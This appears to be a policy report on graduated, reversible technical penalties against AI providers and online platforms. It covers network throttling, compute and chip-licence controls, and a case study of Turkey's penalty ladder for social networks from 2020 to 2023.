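# Graduated, Reversible Technical Penalties Against AI Providers and Online Platforms That Do Not Comply

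## What is a graduated, reversible technical penalty?

A graduated, reversible technical penalty is a sanction that degrades a company's service in steps while the company breaks a rule, and ends when the company complies. Turkey adopted one for online game platforms in May 2026. If a platform ignores a warning and two fines, the telecoms regulator can ask a judge to cut its internet bandwidth by 30%, and later by up to 50%. According to a summary on the legal directory Chambers' site, the cuts end as soon as the platform complies, and its fines fall to a quarter of their original amount.

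A government could treat an AI provider in much the same way, by slowing traffic to its app or limiting the computing power behind it. An AI provider is a company that offers an AI model, or a service built on one, through an app, a website or a programming interface (which lets other companies' software use the model). Most of the direct evidence comes from social media platforms, though, and it applies only partly to AI providers. A social network sells its users' attention, which it loses when pages load slowly. An AI provider sells computation, often to businesses that have built their own products on it, so a slowdown also affects customers who may never have heard of the dispute.

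### Graduated, reversible, technical

The three properties are separate, and plenty of ordinary sanctions have only one or two of them.

A penalty is graduated if it gets harsher as noncompliance continues. If a government fixes the sequence of steps in advance, the penalty is a penalty ladder. A fine that starts at €10,000 a day and doubles every week is a penalty ladder, but it is a financial penalty. A technical penalty acts directly on the service or its computing resources.

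Throttling, the milder kind of technical penalty, means deliberately slowing a service's traffic or computation. Blocking means cutting off all access to it within a territory. A block imposed all at once is a technical penalty but not a graduated one, and Turkish courts use such blocks freely in gaming, the industry that the new ladder covers. *Steam’de 255 oyunun sayfası erişime engelli* (2026), a notice from Turkey's Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD), reports that courts had ordered the pages of 255 games on the online store Steam blocked or removed by 25 September 2026. The association later counted 1,281, up 67% in a month, according to the news item *Engellenen oyun sayısı son bir ayda yüzde 67 arttı*.

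*New Obligations Imposed on Gaming Companies under Law No. 5651* (Erdem, 2026) describes a bandwidth restriction as leaving the platform open but "substantially harder to use in practice". How much harder depends on what the service does. If the cut falls evenly on every user's connection, a one-hour game download takes about 86 minutes after a 30% cut and two hours after a 50% cut. A chatbot that returns a few paragraphs of text needs far less data, so its users might not notice either cut. Deep enough throttling comes close to a block. The IETF, the body that develops the internet's technical standards, noted in a 2023 survey of censorship methods that a slowed service can become so bad that people switch to another or, if they have no alternative, stop communicating.

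Turkey also has a penalty that, taken alone, is reversible but neither graduated nor technical. According to the law firm CMS's *Türkiye’s amends Internet Law with new framework for digital game platforms*, a social network that persists in breaking the rules can face a ban on new advertising from taxpayers resident in Turkey. The ban costs the network revenue without slowing its service, and it ends when the network complies. It is one step in a longer series of penalties but has no steps of its own.

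Some proposals would build penalties into AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that needs a time-limited cryptographic licence, a version of what other proposals call an offline licence, to perform certain actions. An authority would punish a developer by declining to renew the licence. If the hardware needs a licence for everything it does, this amounts to a remote off-switch, which is technical and reversible but not graduated. The proposal mentions softening the penalty by always allowing a basic set of safe actions. Such penalties are still a long way from use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and put enforcement built into the chip among the least mature.

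### Lifting the penalty and repairing the harm

Almost any throttle or block is reversible in the weak sense that an official can switch it off. Automatic reversal is stronger because the penalty ends as soon as the target meets a stated condition, with no new political decision. At least on paper, Turkey's *Sosyal Hizmetler Kanunu ve Bazı Kanunlarda Değişiklik Yapılmasına Dair Kanun* (Resmî Gazete, 2026) provides for automatic reversal, since court orders that cut a platform's bandwidth become void once the platform fulfils its obligation.

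To increase the penalty, the head of the regulator has to apply to a judge for each cut. For the deeper cut, the judge can choose a figure below the maximum, but not below 30%. Officials therefore have discretion over increasing the penalty but, in principle, none over lifting it. Someone still has to decide whether the platform has complied, though, and a vague obligation gives that person room to prolong the penalty. Chip licences would have the opposite default, because they would lapse automatically and someone would have to decide to restore service.

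Even a penalty that lifts automatically does not undo the effects it had while in force. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is about punishing AI systems themselves, proposes that enforcers limit a system's electricity or computing power and, for the gravest offences, turn it off. If the verdict was wrong, they could "dust the machine off and turn it back on". That may restore the machine, but it doesn't reverse the losses of the company that runs it or the people who rely on it. Users who moved to a competitor during a month of slow service may not return. Restoring full service also doesn't recover the sales a shop lost because its customer support ran on the throttled model, or help a translator who has already missed a deadline.

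The company's part of this permanent loss makes the penalty work, because a company that expected to recover everything on the day it complied would have little reason to hurry. Its users' losses are harder to justify, because the users broke no rule. Automatic reversal limits how long this collateral damage continues but does not repair it.

### Compliance, containment and suppression

Governments slow or cut off services for different reasons, using much the same equipment.

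Turkey's graduated penalties for game platforms exist to force compliance. Slowing every download from a game store is meant to make the store rate its games and install parental controls. It does not directly protect children from unrated games, because they can still download them, though more slowly.

Restricting a service to contain a danger is different from penalizing a provider for non-compliance. Suppose an AI model turns out to give usable help with writing malware, and a regulator orders the provider to restrict access while its engineers fix the fault. The restriction helps immediately, whatever the provider does next. Its severity should depend on the danger, not on how stubborn the company is, so if the danger is grave, it makes little sense to start with a mild restriction.

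Another aim is to suppress speech by stopping people from reading something or talking to one another. *Systemization of Pluggable Transports for Censorship Resistance* (2014) describes an analysis of Iranian network data from January 2010 to 2013 that found two extended periods in which download speeds fell by 77% and 69%, plus eight or nine shorter ones. These periods often coincided with protests, holidays or important anniversaries. Slowing the network gave the government deniability, since users cannot easily tell a deliberate slowdown from a fault.

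Whether a government can plausibly deny slowing a service is a useful clue to its purpose. A government that wants a company to obey has to tell it what to do and what will happen otherwise, and a company that mistakes the penalty for congestion learns neither. The intended effect on users also differs. The IETF reports that Iran has throttled encrypted web traffic to encourage people to use unencrypted connections, which are easier to monitor. When the aim is a company's compliance, losing users is a drawback rather than the goal.

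This report assesses technical penalties as a way to force compliance. It also considers their use for containment and suppression, because those cases show how slowing a service affects it and its users. However, a censor's success in suppressing speech is not evidence that a company would have complied. These purposes can also overlap. An order to delete posts by a politician's critics both demands compliance and suppresses speech. A penalty that enforces such an order may be effective, but that does not make it more justified.

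### Why not just fine them, or ban them?

Fines are the usual tool. A common complaint is that they are too small, but this is the weakest objection to them because a legislature can tie fines to revenue. Turkey does this for social networks, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. In its game rules, the largest single fine is 30 million lira, about €565,000 by CMS's conversion. A platform that incurred both fines at their maximum, 40 million lira in total, and then complied would owe a quarter of that, or roughly €190,000, which is very little for a global game store.

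A company can contest a fine for years, and if it has no assets in the country, the regulator may never collect. Both problems are hard to fix through legislation, though Turkey's new rules partly address the second by requiring foreign game platforms with more than 100,000 daily accesses from Turkey to appoint a local representative. A bandwidth cut doesn't require the company to pay or cooperate, because the order goes to internet access providers, which have four hours to carry it out.

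The Turkish version is still slow. A platform has 30 days to comply at each stage, so the first cut can come no sooner than 90 days after the formal notice. Because the obligations took effect on 1 November 2026, no game platform can face a cut before the end of January 2027.

Unlike a small fine, a ban on a popular service hurts its users at once. The company knows that the government will have to face their anger, so it may reasonably bet that the ban won't come or won't last. The IETF calls the still more drastic step of disconnecting a whole network politically expensive and normally a last resort. Users can also get round bans, which is known as circumvention. When Turkey blocked Twitter in March 2014 by tampering with the system that turns web names into addresses, circumvention was so easy that Twitter became more popular, until access providers started blocking the addresses themselves.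 Users can get round throttling on the network too, since a virtual private network (VPN) can hide from the access provider which service a customer is using.

*Content Moderation Remedies* (Goldman, 2021) found the same all-or-nothing habit in a related field, the measures that platforms take against users who break their rules. Many laws treat removal as the only remedy, although platforms have tried dozens of others. When a doctored video of the US politician Nancy Pelosi spread in 2019, YouTube removed it, Twitter left it up, and Facebook kept it but added a notice to discourage sharing. The parallel is loose, because a platform has full control over its users' accounts and most governments have less control over a foreign company. But it suggests that lawmakers overlook middle options as much out of habit as because they have judged them to be worse.

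A middle option might add threat credibility, which is how strongly the target believes that the government will punish refusal. A modest penalty that a government would impose can influence the target more than a drastic one that it wouldn't. The target also needs assurance, which is the promise that compliance will end the penalty and that no new punishment will follow.

A little algebra shows how the two fit together. Say that refusal brings a penalty costing the company *P* with probability *r*, and that even after complying it faces the same penalty with probability *s*. If compliance costs *C*, then complying pays only when

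*C* < (*r* − *s*) × *P*.

Credibility raises *r* and assurance lowers *s*. If the government is likely to throttle the company whatever it does, *r* and *s* are close together, and even an enormous penalty gives the company little reason to comply. Automatic reversal should help by lowering *s*. The mild first steps of a graduated penalty make the threat easier to believe, but they also make it less harmful to ignore. Evidence is needed to determine which effect is larger.

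### What would count as success

The obvious test of such a penalty is whether the target complied, but the target might have complied anyway. İFÖD's *Google, Türkiye’deki şirketinin faaliyet alanına Google Play oyun platformu temsilciliğini ekledi* (2026) recorded on 26 October that Google's Turkish company had expanded its registered business to include representing Google Play as a game platform. The company did this days before Turkey's game rules took effect, when no penalty was possible yet. The threat of a penalty may have prompted Google to act, or Google may have been willing to follow the rule without one, given that the same company already played the equivalent role for YouTube.

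It also matters what the company complied with. Naming a representative costs much less than checking every user's age or withdrawing a profitable AI model, so a long record of inexpensive concessions by social networks would be weak evidence of how an AI provider would respond to an expensive demand. Users can also lose access to content without the company complying. In September 2026, court orders had made 255 game pages on Steam unavailable in Turkey, but according to İFÖD, Steam had not yet hidden the games from Turkish users.

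The speed of compliance needs to be measured from both the original demand and the first technical step. If a company complies one week after its traffic slows but two years after the original order, the first measure shows that it was very slow to obey the law, and the second shows that it responded quickly to the penalty.

The harm a penalty does to everyone else also counts. According to the IETF, China once blocked all traffic to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for three days because of a single repository. Nearly all of the people cut off had nothing to do with the offending material. Courts weigh such harm when they assess proportionality, which is the test of whether a measure serves a legitimate aim, is necessary for that aim, and does no more harm than the aim justifies.

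Finally, even if the company complied, the penalty failed in one respect if the government kept the throttle on, or lifted it and came back a month later with a new demand. Other companies will have noticed, and they will put *s* higher the next time.

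## How can an AI service be slowed down, and who can do it?

A question typed into a chatbot goes through the user's internet provider to the AI company's servers, which pass it to AI chips, often in a data centre that belongs to a separate cloud company. A government can try to slow the service at any of these points. Doing so requires the cooperation of different people at each point, and a government with power over one group may have none over the others.

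### The internet provider

To throttle a service on the network, an internet provider has to pick out that service's traffic and limit its speed.

An internet provider can slow a connection to a chatbot even when it is encrypted. The provider can't read the user's encrypted messages, but before encryption starts, the user's device sends an opening message that normally includes the site's name in readable form. The name allows a server that hosts many sites to connect the user to the right one. Deep packet inspection equipment, which examines the contents of passing data as well as its address, compares the name with a list and slows the connection if it finds a match.

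Data travels in small packets, and the equipment can delay or discard those that exceed the limit. The sender has to resend discarded packets and slows down, so a page stops and starts as it loads. Telecoms companies used this method before governments did. According to Meduza's *Throttling Twitter traffic in Russia*, Russian operators were limiting file-sharing traffic around 2011 to keep it from overwhelming their networks.

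On 10 March 2021, Russia began throttling Twitter to make it delete posts, the first known case of a country slowing one chosen service nationwide. Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2021), in *Throttling Twitter*, tested eight connections inside Russia, half of them mobile and half landline, and found throttling on seven. They recorded the eighth connection fetching a 383 KB image from Twitter, then replayed the recording between the other connections and a server at their own university. The replay didn't use Twitter's servers but still ran at only 130 to 150 kbit/s, so the image took more than 20 seconds to arrive. The throttling stopped when they scrambled the whole recording, but continued when they scrambled everything except the opening message, which contains the site's name. These tests ruled out congestion or a fault at Twitter and showed that the site's name alone triggered the slowdown.

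The limit was much the same across internet providers, which suggested central control. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, later confirmed that it had used its own inspection boxes. According to Human Rights Watch's *Russia*, every Russian internet provider has had to install these boxes since 2019. *TSPU* (Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues, 2022), a study named after the Russian abbreviation for the boxes, found them in 650 networks. The boxes let the regulator impose a restriction across the country at once without relying on each provider's skills or equipment. Russia took about three years to get from the idea to this point. A government without such boxes has to send orders to each provider and rely on the equipment that provider has.

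The regulator's first attempt also slowed sites unrelated to Twitter. Its rule matched any domain name containing "t.co", the address of Twitter's link shortener, which included every name ending in "t.com". Foreign Policy (2021) reported that many other domains were throttled, including Microsoft.com and Reddit.com. On the same day, according to The Moscow Times (2021), government websites including Kremlin.ru had outages and traffic to the state telecoms company Rostelecom fell by as much as 24%, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the throttling caused these problems. The regulator took more than 24 hours to correct the rule. A similar rule for names ending in "twitter.com" stayed in force until about 2 April, so an unrelated site called throttletwitter.com would have been slowed too.

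Even a correct rule is fairly blunt, because the equipment can identify sites but not what people do on them. Xue and colleagues found that one of the throttled addresses also supplied code that Twitter needed to work, although Roskomnadzor had said it was slowing only pictures, audio and video. A regulator could slow an AI provider's chatbot website without slowing its programming interface if the two have different addresses, but it couldn't slow the free version of a chatbot without also slowing the service for a hospital that uses the same address. Some providers also sell their models through large cloud companies' platforms, under the cloud company's address. A throttle on the AI provider's own address would miss those customers, and a throttle on the cloud company's address would affect thousands of unrelated businesses.

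The speed limit is easy to adjust. When Russia throttled Twitter and Facebook again in late February 2022, it set the limit at 600 to 700 bytes per second, about one twenty-fifth of the limit used the year before. On 4 March the regulator blocked both platforms instead. The same kind of equipment can throttle and block, so a government that installs it for the mild penalty can also use it for the harshest one.

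Lifting a throttle is just as easy, and a regulator can lift only part of it. In May 2021 Roskomnadzor ended the slowdown on landlines but kept it on mobile connections. Two months earlier, one provider, OBIT, reportedly had to take the boxes out of its network to recover from an outage, which unintentionally stopped the throttling on that connection for about two days.

Besides VPNs, users can use software that splits the opening message across several packets, which the Russian equipment couldn't reassemble in 2021. Browsers and websites can also encrypt the site's name. An AI provider's business customers may also avoid throttling if they connect from data centres. In the 2022 study, Xue and colleagues found heavy censorship on all three of their home connections in Russia but little or none on the servers they rented in data centres. If throttling follows the same pattern, a company whose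 servers send requests to an AI model might notice no slowdown, while its employees struggle to use the same model at home.

### What a bandwidth limit would do to an AI service

Twitter carries many pictures and videos, so a limit of 130 kbit/s badly degrades the service. Much of what AI services deliver is text, which takes far less data.

Language models produce text in tokens, short pieces of words that average about four bytes in English. A chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second therefore sends about 200 bytes a second, or 1.6 kbit/s. The formatting data around each token can be much larger than the token, but even if it made the stream 50 times as big, the resulting 80 kbit/s would still be under the limit. The table compares this with tasks that transfer more data, at the Russian limits of 2021 and 2022. The task sizes are illustrative, and the times assume that the connection runs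 at the limit throughout.

| Task | Data | At 130 kbit/s (2021) | At 650 bytes/s (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot text, 50 tokens a second | 200 bytes a second | No delay | Delay if formatting more than triples the data |
| Uploading 200,000 tokens of documents | 800 KB | 49 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Receiving an image | 2 MB | 2 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Receiving a minute of video | 20 MB | 21 minutes | 8.5 hours |

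At the 2021 limit, a user would hardly notice the slowdown when asking an AI service for a recipe but would give up on generating a video. When Russia later slowed YouTube, videos became almost impossible to watch without a VPN, and by December 2024 the site's traffic in Russia had fallen to 20% of its normal level, according to Meduza's *From YouTube to boob tube* (2025).

Programming assistants fall in between. Many of them work in steps and send the model a long record of the job at every step. If each step meant uploading 200,000 tokens, the uploads for a 40-step job would take 33 minutes. If the assistant ran entirely in the AI company's data centre and sent back only the finished program, the same limit would make little difference. The same penalty could therefore affect two competing products very differently, for reasons unrelated to either company's conduct.

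Text chatbots are most vulnerable to a speed limit when someone first visits the site. A website that must load 5 MB of code before anyone can type would take about five minutes to load at 130 kbit/s. People who have already installed the app avoid most of this wait, so the company would lose more new users than existing ones.

A government that wanted to make text chat unpleasant would do better to add delay than to cut bandwidth. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) lists delay, packet loss and irregular timing alongside reduced bandwidth as ways to degrade a connection. Delay would harm live voice conversations most, because a pause of a few seconds ruins them even though compressed speech needs little bandwidth. A law written in terms of bandwidth, such as Turkey's for game platforms, wouldn't authorise added delay. The largest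 cut that Turkey's law allows would still leave an ordinary 50 Mbit/s home connection with about 15,000 times the speed that a chatbot's text needs.

### The AI company's own servers

The AI company can slow its service far more precisely than any internet provider can. It already uses rate limits, which cap how many requests or tokens a customer can use in a given time, so that a few heavy users don't take up all its computing power. It also decides which customers get which models and features. On a government's order, it could halve the limit for free users in one country or switch off only image generation, and it could exempt hospitals. Most of these measures involve changing a setting, so the company could apply or reverse them within minutes.

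Rate limits also slow text-based services. Suppose a law firm's AI agent uses two million tokens an hour to read contracts. A limit of 500,000 tokens an hour would make an hour's work take four hours, while a bandwidth limit might not slow it at all.

A company ordered to slow its own service would be punishing itself. If it has already refused to obey the original order, it can refuse this one too, or apply the limit only partly. The government would need another penalty, such as a fine or a block, to enforce the slowdown, and it could just as well attach that penalty to the original order. It would also have to check that the service had slowed. It could open test accounts and time the answers, but the company could learn to recognise those accounts and treat them differently.

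Limits that a company applies to its own service are better suited to containing a danger than to forcing compliance. A company that agrees its model has a fault can restrict the faulty feature and keep the rest of the service open, but one that disputes the order has a strong incentive to choose the restriction its customers will notice least.

To limit a service in only one country, the company has to know where its users are. A VPN can make a user appear to be in another country, although the company can also check which country the user's payment card comes from. Business customers are harder to sort by country, since a firm in one country may build an app on the model and sell it in others.

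### Cloud companies

Many AI providers rent some or all of their chips from cloud companies. A government with authority over a cloud company can order it to cut the number of chips a provider may use, or to close the provider's account. The cloud company can do this without the provider's consent, and it has less to lose by obeying than the provider would, though it does lose business.

Cloud companies already have most of the information they would need. Ansari notes that they record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, along with power use and network traffic, for billing and fraud detection. Ansari rates these records as usable for monitoring now. Ansari also describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The same count could be used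 to measure usage for a penalty.

A cut in chips wouldn't slow the service in proportion. For example, a provider that rents 100 chips and needs 60 at its busiest hour could lose 30 without users noticing. If it lost 50, it could serve only five in six requests at that hour. To predict how large a cut would affect users, the regulator would have to know how much spare capacity the provider has, and the provider has an interest in keeping that secret.

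The company would also choose who bears the loss. It could protect its paying customers and cut off free users, or keep everyone's service running and postpone training its next model. A regulator might prefer postponed training, since it hurts the company without depriving anyone of a service they already use. To require this, the regulator would need to tell training from other work. Ansari reports that software did this with 95% accuracy in tests on ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

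Cloud companies can restore access quickly, unless they have rented the chips to someone else in the meantime. A cautious order would require them to keep the chips idle, and someone would have to pay for them.

This kind of control does not work on an AI provider that owns its data centres, or on one that rents from several companies, unless the government applies it to all of them. Identity checks like those at banks would make it harder for a penalized company to open a new account through a subsidiary. The United States imposed such checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies by executive order in 2023 and revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari considers identity checks feasible in the near term but warns that a customer refused by one cloud company can split its work among others, including some abroad.

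### AI chips

Controls built into the chip would apply no matter who owned the data centre. The best-known proposal is the offline licence, which the chip would check itself, without needing a constant connection to the authority that issued it.

In one design that Ansari reviews, each chip would contain thousands of tiny security circuits. A circuit would generate a random number, and the authority would issue a licence for that number, signed with a secret key. The circuit would check the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer had fixed permanently in the chip. Because the number would be new each time, the owner couldn't reuse an old licence. A valid licence would add to an allowance, and every computation would reduce it. Once the allowance reached zero, the chip would stop working until it received another licence. Ansari estimates that 10,000 of these circuits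 would take up less than 1% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains why an authority would wait for a licence to run out instead of sending a signal to stop. The owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the signal, but can't gain anything by blocking a renewal.

Withholding a licence therefore takes effect slowly but can be reversed quickly. If a licence lasts 90 days, a company that loses its right to renew could keep operating for up to 90 days. Once it complies, the authority can issue a new licence the same day. Shorter licences would make the penalty take effect sooner, but a fault at the authority could then stop compliant companies' chips.

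An authority could apply the penalty in steps by renewing licences for only some of a company's chips, even though the licence for each chip is all or nothing. For example, it could refuse 10% of renewals in the first month and 30% in the second. This would work much like cutting rented capacity in steps, with the same uncertainty about when users would start to notice.

A designer could also make an unlicensed chip run slowly instead of stopping. At 1% of normal performance, an answer that usually takes ten seconds would take nearly 17 minutes, which amounts to a block for anyone using a chatbot. The remaining 1% might let engineers save their work or shut a system down in an orderly way, but it wouldn't make the penalty mild.

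Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a more ambitious version. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which would sit between the chip and the outside world and check what the chip is doing. The second processor could enforce detailed rules, such as letting a company run its existing models but not train larger ones. The safe uses still allowed after a licence lapses could include work on groups of chips too small to be dangerous, and tasks that an authority has approved in advance, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards.

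For a technical penalty, this baseline is the scheme's most attractive feature. A company that broke a rule could keep serving its current customers but couldn't develop its next product, so most of the harm would fall on the company rather than on people who depend on its service. But officials couldn't reliably correct a mistake in the baseline later, because they couldn't force owners to update it. And if officials permanently approved a model and then found that it was dangerous, the chips would keep running it.

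None of these chip controls is ready for use as a penalty. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. If work started at the end of 2026, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A cheaper option would adapt the performance counters that chips already contain, but those were designed to find faults, and an owner determined to cheat could access them through the chip's own control software. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list further unsolved problems, including physical tampering and the risk of exposing trade secrets. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a worldwide "pause button" for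 AI training and think there is little time left to build it, but even they accept that some of the hardware isn't ready.

A regulator would also have to know which chips a company uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but could identify the facilities housing only 15% of the total. The paper is about treaties, under which even a small hidden facility could be a disaster. The problem is less serious for a penalty against a well-known AI provider, which can't serve millions of customers from a small hidden facility. The regulator also doesn't need to find every chip if it can cut off most of them.

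Very few governments would probably control the licences. O'Gara and colleagues note that a handful of companies, most of them in the United States or allied countries, dominate AI chip design and manufacture. A regulator in Turkey or Vietnam would have to ask a foreign government for help, and that government might refuse or want something in return.

Other countries have reason to object to this. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected risks of remote tracking and shutdown in a chip it sold there, after US lawmakers proposed that exported AI chips should carry location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such backdoor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes to address such suspicion by making the designs public and allowing licences that need signatures from several governments. That would make it harder for one country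 to abuse the switch, but needing several governments to agree would also make an ordinary penalty for breaking national law very slow to impose.

### Downloaded models and computing abroad

All these controls work only when the AI provider runs the service. Some companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The company can't slow down or take back those copies. A penalty can still hurt the company through whatever else it sells, such as a hosted version of the same model, but it won't restrict the downloaded copies.

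A government could throttle the sites that offer model files. At 130 kbit/s, a 100 GB model would take about 71 days to download. But one person could bring in a copy through a VPN or on a hard drive, and others could then share it. Chip controls might prevent people from running the largest models without permission, if the chips had them. Smaller models run on ordinary gaming hardware, which most of the proposals leave out.

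Open-weight models also affect penalties against companies that don't publish their model weights. If a regulator throttles a chatbot, its users may switch to a free open-weight model. This has some advantages when the regulator is trying to force compliance, because the company loses customers faster and the public loses less. But if the goal is to contain a dangerous capability, switching is much worse, since users may move to a model that nobody can restrict.

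An AI provider can also move its computing. If a government orders local cloud companies to cut off the provider, the provider can rent chips in another country and serve the same users from there, with an extra delay of a fraction of a second. Moving is expensive for a company that has built its own data centres, and finding enough chips elsewhere may take a long time, so a country that hosts a large share of a provider's computing has real power over it. Without foreign help, a country that has many of the provider's users but few of its chips can act only on the network, where an ordinary bandwidth cut would barely affect a text chatbot.

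## Did Turkey's legal ladder of penalties make platforms comply?

Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Twitter all complied with the same Turkish demand between late 2020 and March 2021. Turkey had fined them and threatened to throttle their bandwidth, but had not yet throttled it. This is the closest thing to a real test of a graduated, reversible technical penalty, although it tested only the threat of throttling.

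Law 7253, in force from October 2020, amended Turkey's internet law (Law 5651) to require every foreign social network with more than a million daily accesses from Turkey to appoint a local representative. The representative would answer users' complaints and carry out orders from courts and the telecoms regulator. Çetinkaya and Güngördü (2021) explain in *When national laws and international standards are at odds* that companies with no legal presence in Turkey had until then faced no legal consequences there for ignoring such orders. The government could block a whole platform, and had blocked Twitter, YouTube and Wikipedia. But blocks had led to defeats in court, and by 2020 the president and his ministers were keen users of social media themselves.

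### The 2020 ladder

The amended law, Resmî Gazete's *İnternet Ortamında Yapılan Yayınların Düzenlenmesi ve Bu Yayınlar Yoluyla İşlenen Suçlarla Mücadele* (2007), sets out five steps for a network that appoints nobody:

1. Thirty days after a formal notice, the regulator fines it 10 million lira.
2. After another 30 days, the regulator fines it a further 30 million lira.
3. After another 30 days, the regulator bans taxpayers resident in Turkey from placing new advertising with it.
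4. Three months into the ban, the regulator can ask a judge to cut its bandwidth by 50%.
5. Thirty days after that cut takes effect, the regulator can ask for a cut of up to 90%. The judge can choose a lower figure, but not below 50%.

If the network appoints a representative at any point, the advertising ban ends, the judge's orders lapse automatically, and the network owes only a quarter of its fines. For a network that had incurred both fines, the total fell from 40 million lira (about $5.4 million at the January 2021 exchange rate) to 10 million lira (about $1.3 million).

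This discount gave a network little reason to comply quickly, because it was worth the same 30 million lira the day after the second fine as it would be months later, when bandwidth had been cut by 90%. But it did make complying cheaper, which mattered because appointing a representative would make the fines easier to collect.

### Who gave way, and when

Only VKontakte, a Russian network, had appointed a representative by the deadline of 2 November 2020, according to Daily Sabah's *Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, others fined $1.2M each* (2020). The first fines followed two days later and the second in December. The table combines the newspaper's reports with TRT World's *Twitter to establish legal entity in Turkey* (2021) and a lawyer's account from January 2021 by Coşkun Baylan (2021), in *Did Social Network Platforms Comply with the New Regulations in Turkey?*

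| Platform | When it agreed | Harshest penalty so far | Next penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | By 2 November 2020 | None | First fine |
| YouTube | About mid-December 2020 | Second fine | Advertising ban |
| TikTok | By mid-January 2021 | Fines | Advertising ban |
| Facebook | 18 January 2021 | Second fine | Advertising ban, due the next day |
| Twitter | By 19 March 2021 | Advertising ban | 50% cut, due in April |
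| Pinterest | After 19 March 2021, if at all | Advertising ban | 50% cut, due in April |

Çetinkaya and Güngördü wrote in May 2021 that all the platforms had eventually announced they would comply, but they cite announcements only from YouTube, Twitter, Facebook and TikTok, not from Pinterest.

Most of these dates mark when a company promised to appoint a representative, rather than when it appointed one. Facebook avoided the advertising ban by announcing that it had begun appointing a representative, as Daily Sabah reported, although the law requires an actual appointment. The regulator was evidently willing to stop escalating the penalties once a company made a credible promise. That was sensible, since a company can't set up a Turkish subsidiary immediately, but it also means that the penalties were less automatic than the text of the law suggests.

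### What did the work?

Global Voices' *Turkey reins in social media* credits the fines with making the platforms comply. Çetinkaya and Güngördü think the fines were too small to matter to companies of this size, and that the penalties still to come made them reconsider. They also point out that the companies never disclosed their reasons, so either explanation has to be inferred from the timing.

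The timing suggests that the threat of an advertising ban influenced Facebook more than the fines did. Facebook did not comply after either fine, but agreed to the day before it would have lost new Turkish advertising. YouTube's reason is less clear. It agreed to comply soon after the second fine and about a month before the ban, so either could have prompted the decision.

Twitter held out for two months under the advertising ban, which was incomplete because foreign companies could still pay to reach Turkish users. The ban also hurt Turkish businesses that relied on these platforms to find customers. Twitter gave in about a month before the regulator could ask for the first bandwidth cut. In its statement, Twitter referred to ensuring that the service "remains available for all who use it in Turkey", which suggests it was worried about throttling. This is weak evidence, though, because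 most companies would rather be seen protecting their users than their revenue.

Twitter had good reason to believe the threat. Turkey had blocked the platform before, and has also slowed social media during protests, attacks and disasters. Ömer Fatih Sayan, the deputy minister in charge, had publicly said that the 50% cut would come in April and the 90% cut in May.

Competitors' compliance probably mattered too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned at the time that companies that complied had made it harder for others to resist. In November 2020, carrying out the threat would have meant slowing almost every large social network in Turkey, including Facebook and Instagram, which had more than 30 million users there. By March 2021, only Twitter and Pinterest had not complied. Although the law had not changed, the threat was now easier to carry out, because slowing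 Twitter alone would have annoyed far fewer voters, and more damaging to Twitter, because its users could have moved to rivals running at full speed.

We can't test whether the penalties caused compliance, because all the large platforms faced the same ones on roughly the same dates, which leaves no comparison group. The table would look much the same if the platforms had only needed three to six months to study the law and set up a Turkish company. The order in which they complied may also depend more on differences between the companies than on the penalties, because a network with large advertising sales in Turkey would comply to avoid an advertising ban even if no throttling came after it.

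The law allows one accidental comparison, because it also required the networks to take measures to store Turkish users' data in Turkey but set no specific penalty for failing to do so. By January 2021, most of the networks had agreed to appoint a representative, the duty backed by the ladder of penalties, but Coşkun Baylan found no information that month on whether any had started on data storage. This suggests that the penalties had some effect, although it doesn't show how much was due to the fines and how much to the threat of throttling. Moving data is also much more expensive than naming a representative, so the companies might have put it off anyway.

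### Twitter again, in 2023

In October 2022, Law 7418 tightened the requirement to appoint a representative. A foreign network with more than ten million daily accesses now needed one with full technical, administrative, legal and financial authority. If the representative was a company, the network had to set it up itself as a Turkish branch. Networks that already had a representative got six months to adapt. After that, the regulator could skip the notice and the fines and go straight to the advertising ban.

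On 21 July 2023 the regulator banned new advertising on Twitter for the second time, according to Duvar English's *Turkish authorities ban advertising on Twitter*. Sayan warned on Threads that if Twitter still had no representative after three months, a 50% cut would follow, and then a 90% cut.

The stricter standard probably explains why a company that had agreed to appoint a representative in 2021 was threatened with a penalty again, and why the first penalty threatened was a ban. Duvar English reported the threat but not its outcome, so the episode can't count as a second success for the ladder.

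The second ban also makes the first success look less secure. Twitter's agreement in 2021 kept it free of an advertising ban for about 28 months. If Twitter had let its earlier arrangement lapse, the second ban was ordinary enforcement. But if Turkey had raised its demand after Twitter met the first one, other companies had reason to expect the same treatment. In the first section's formula, that raises *s*, the chance of being penalised even after complying, which makes compliance less attractive.

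### What did the platforms give up?

A representative costs a company like Facebook very little, but the demands the state can make once the representative is there are a larger burden. Networks had to answer complaints about privacy and personal rights within 48 hours, and could owe damages if they left up content for more than 24 hours after learning that a court had found it unlawful. According to Çetinkaya and Güngördü, Turkish authorities were sending the companies up to tens of thousands of removal requests a year, and the courts that handled them almost never ruled in favour of free speech.

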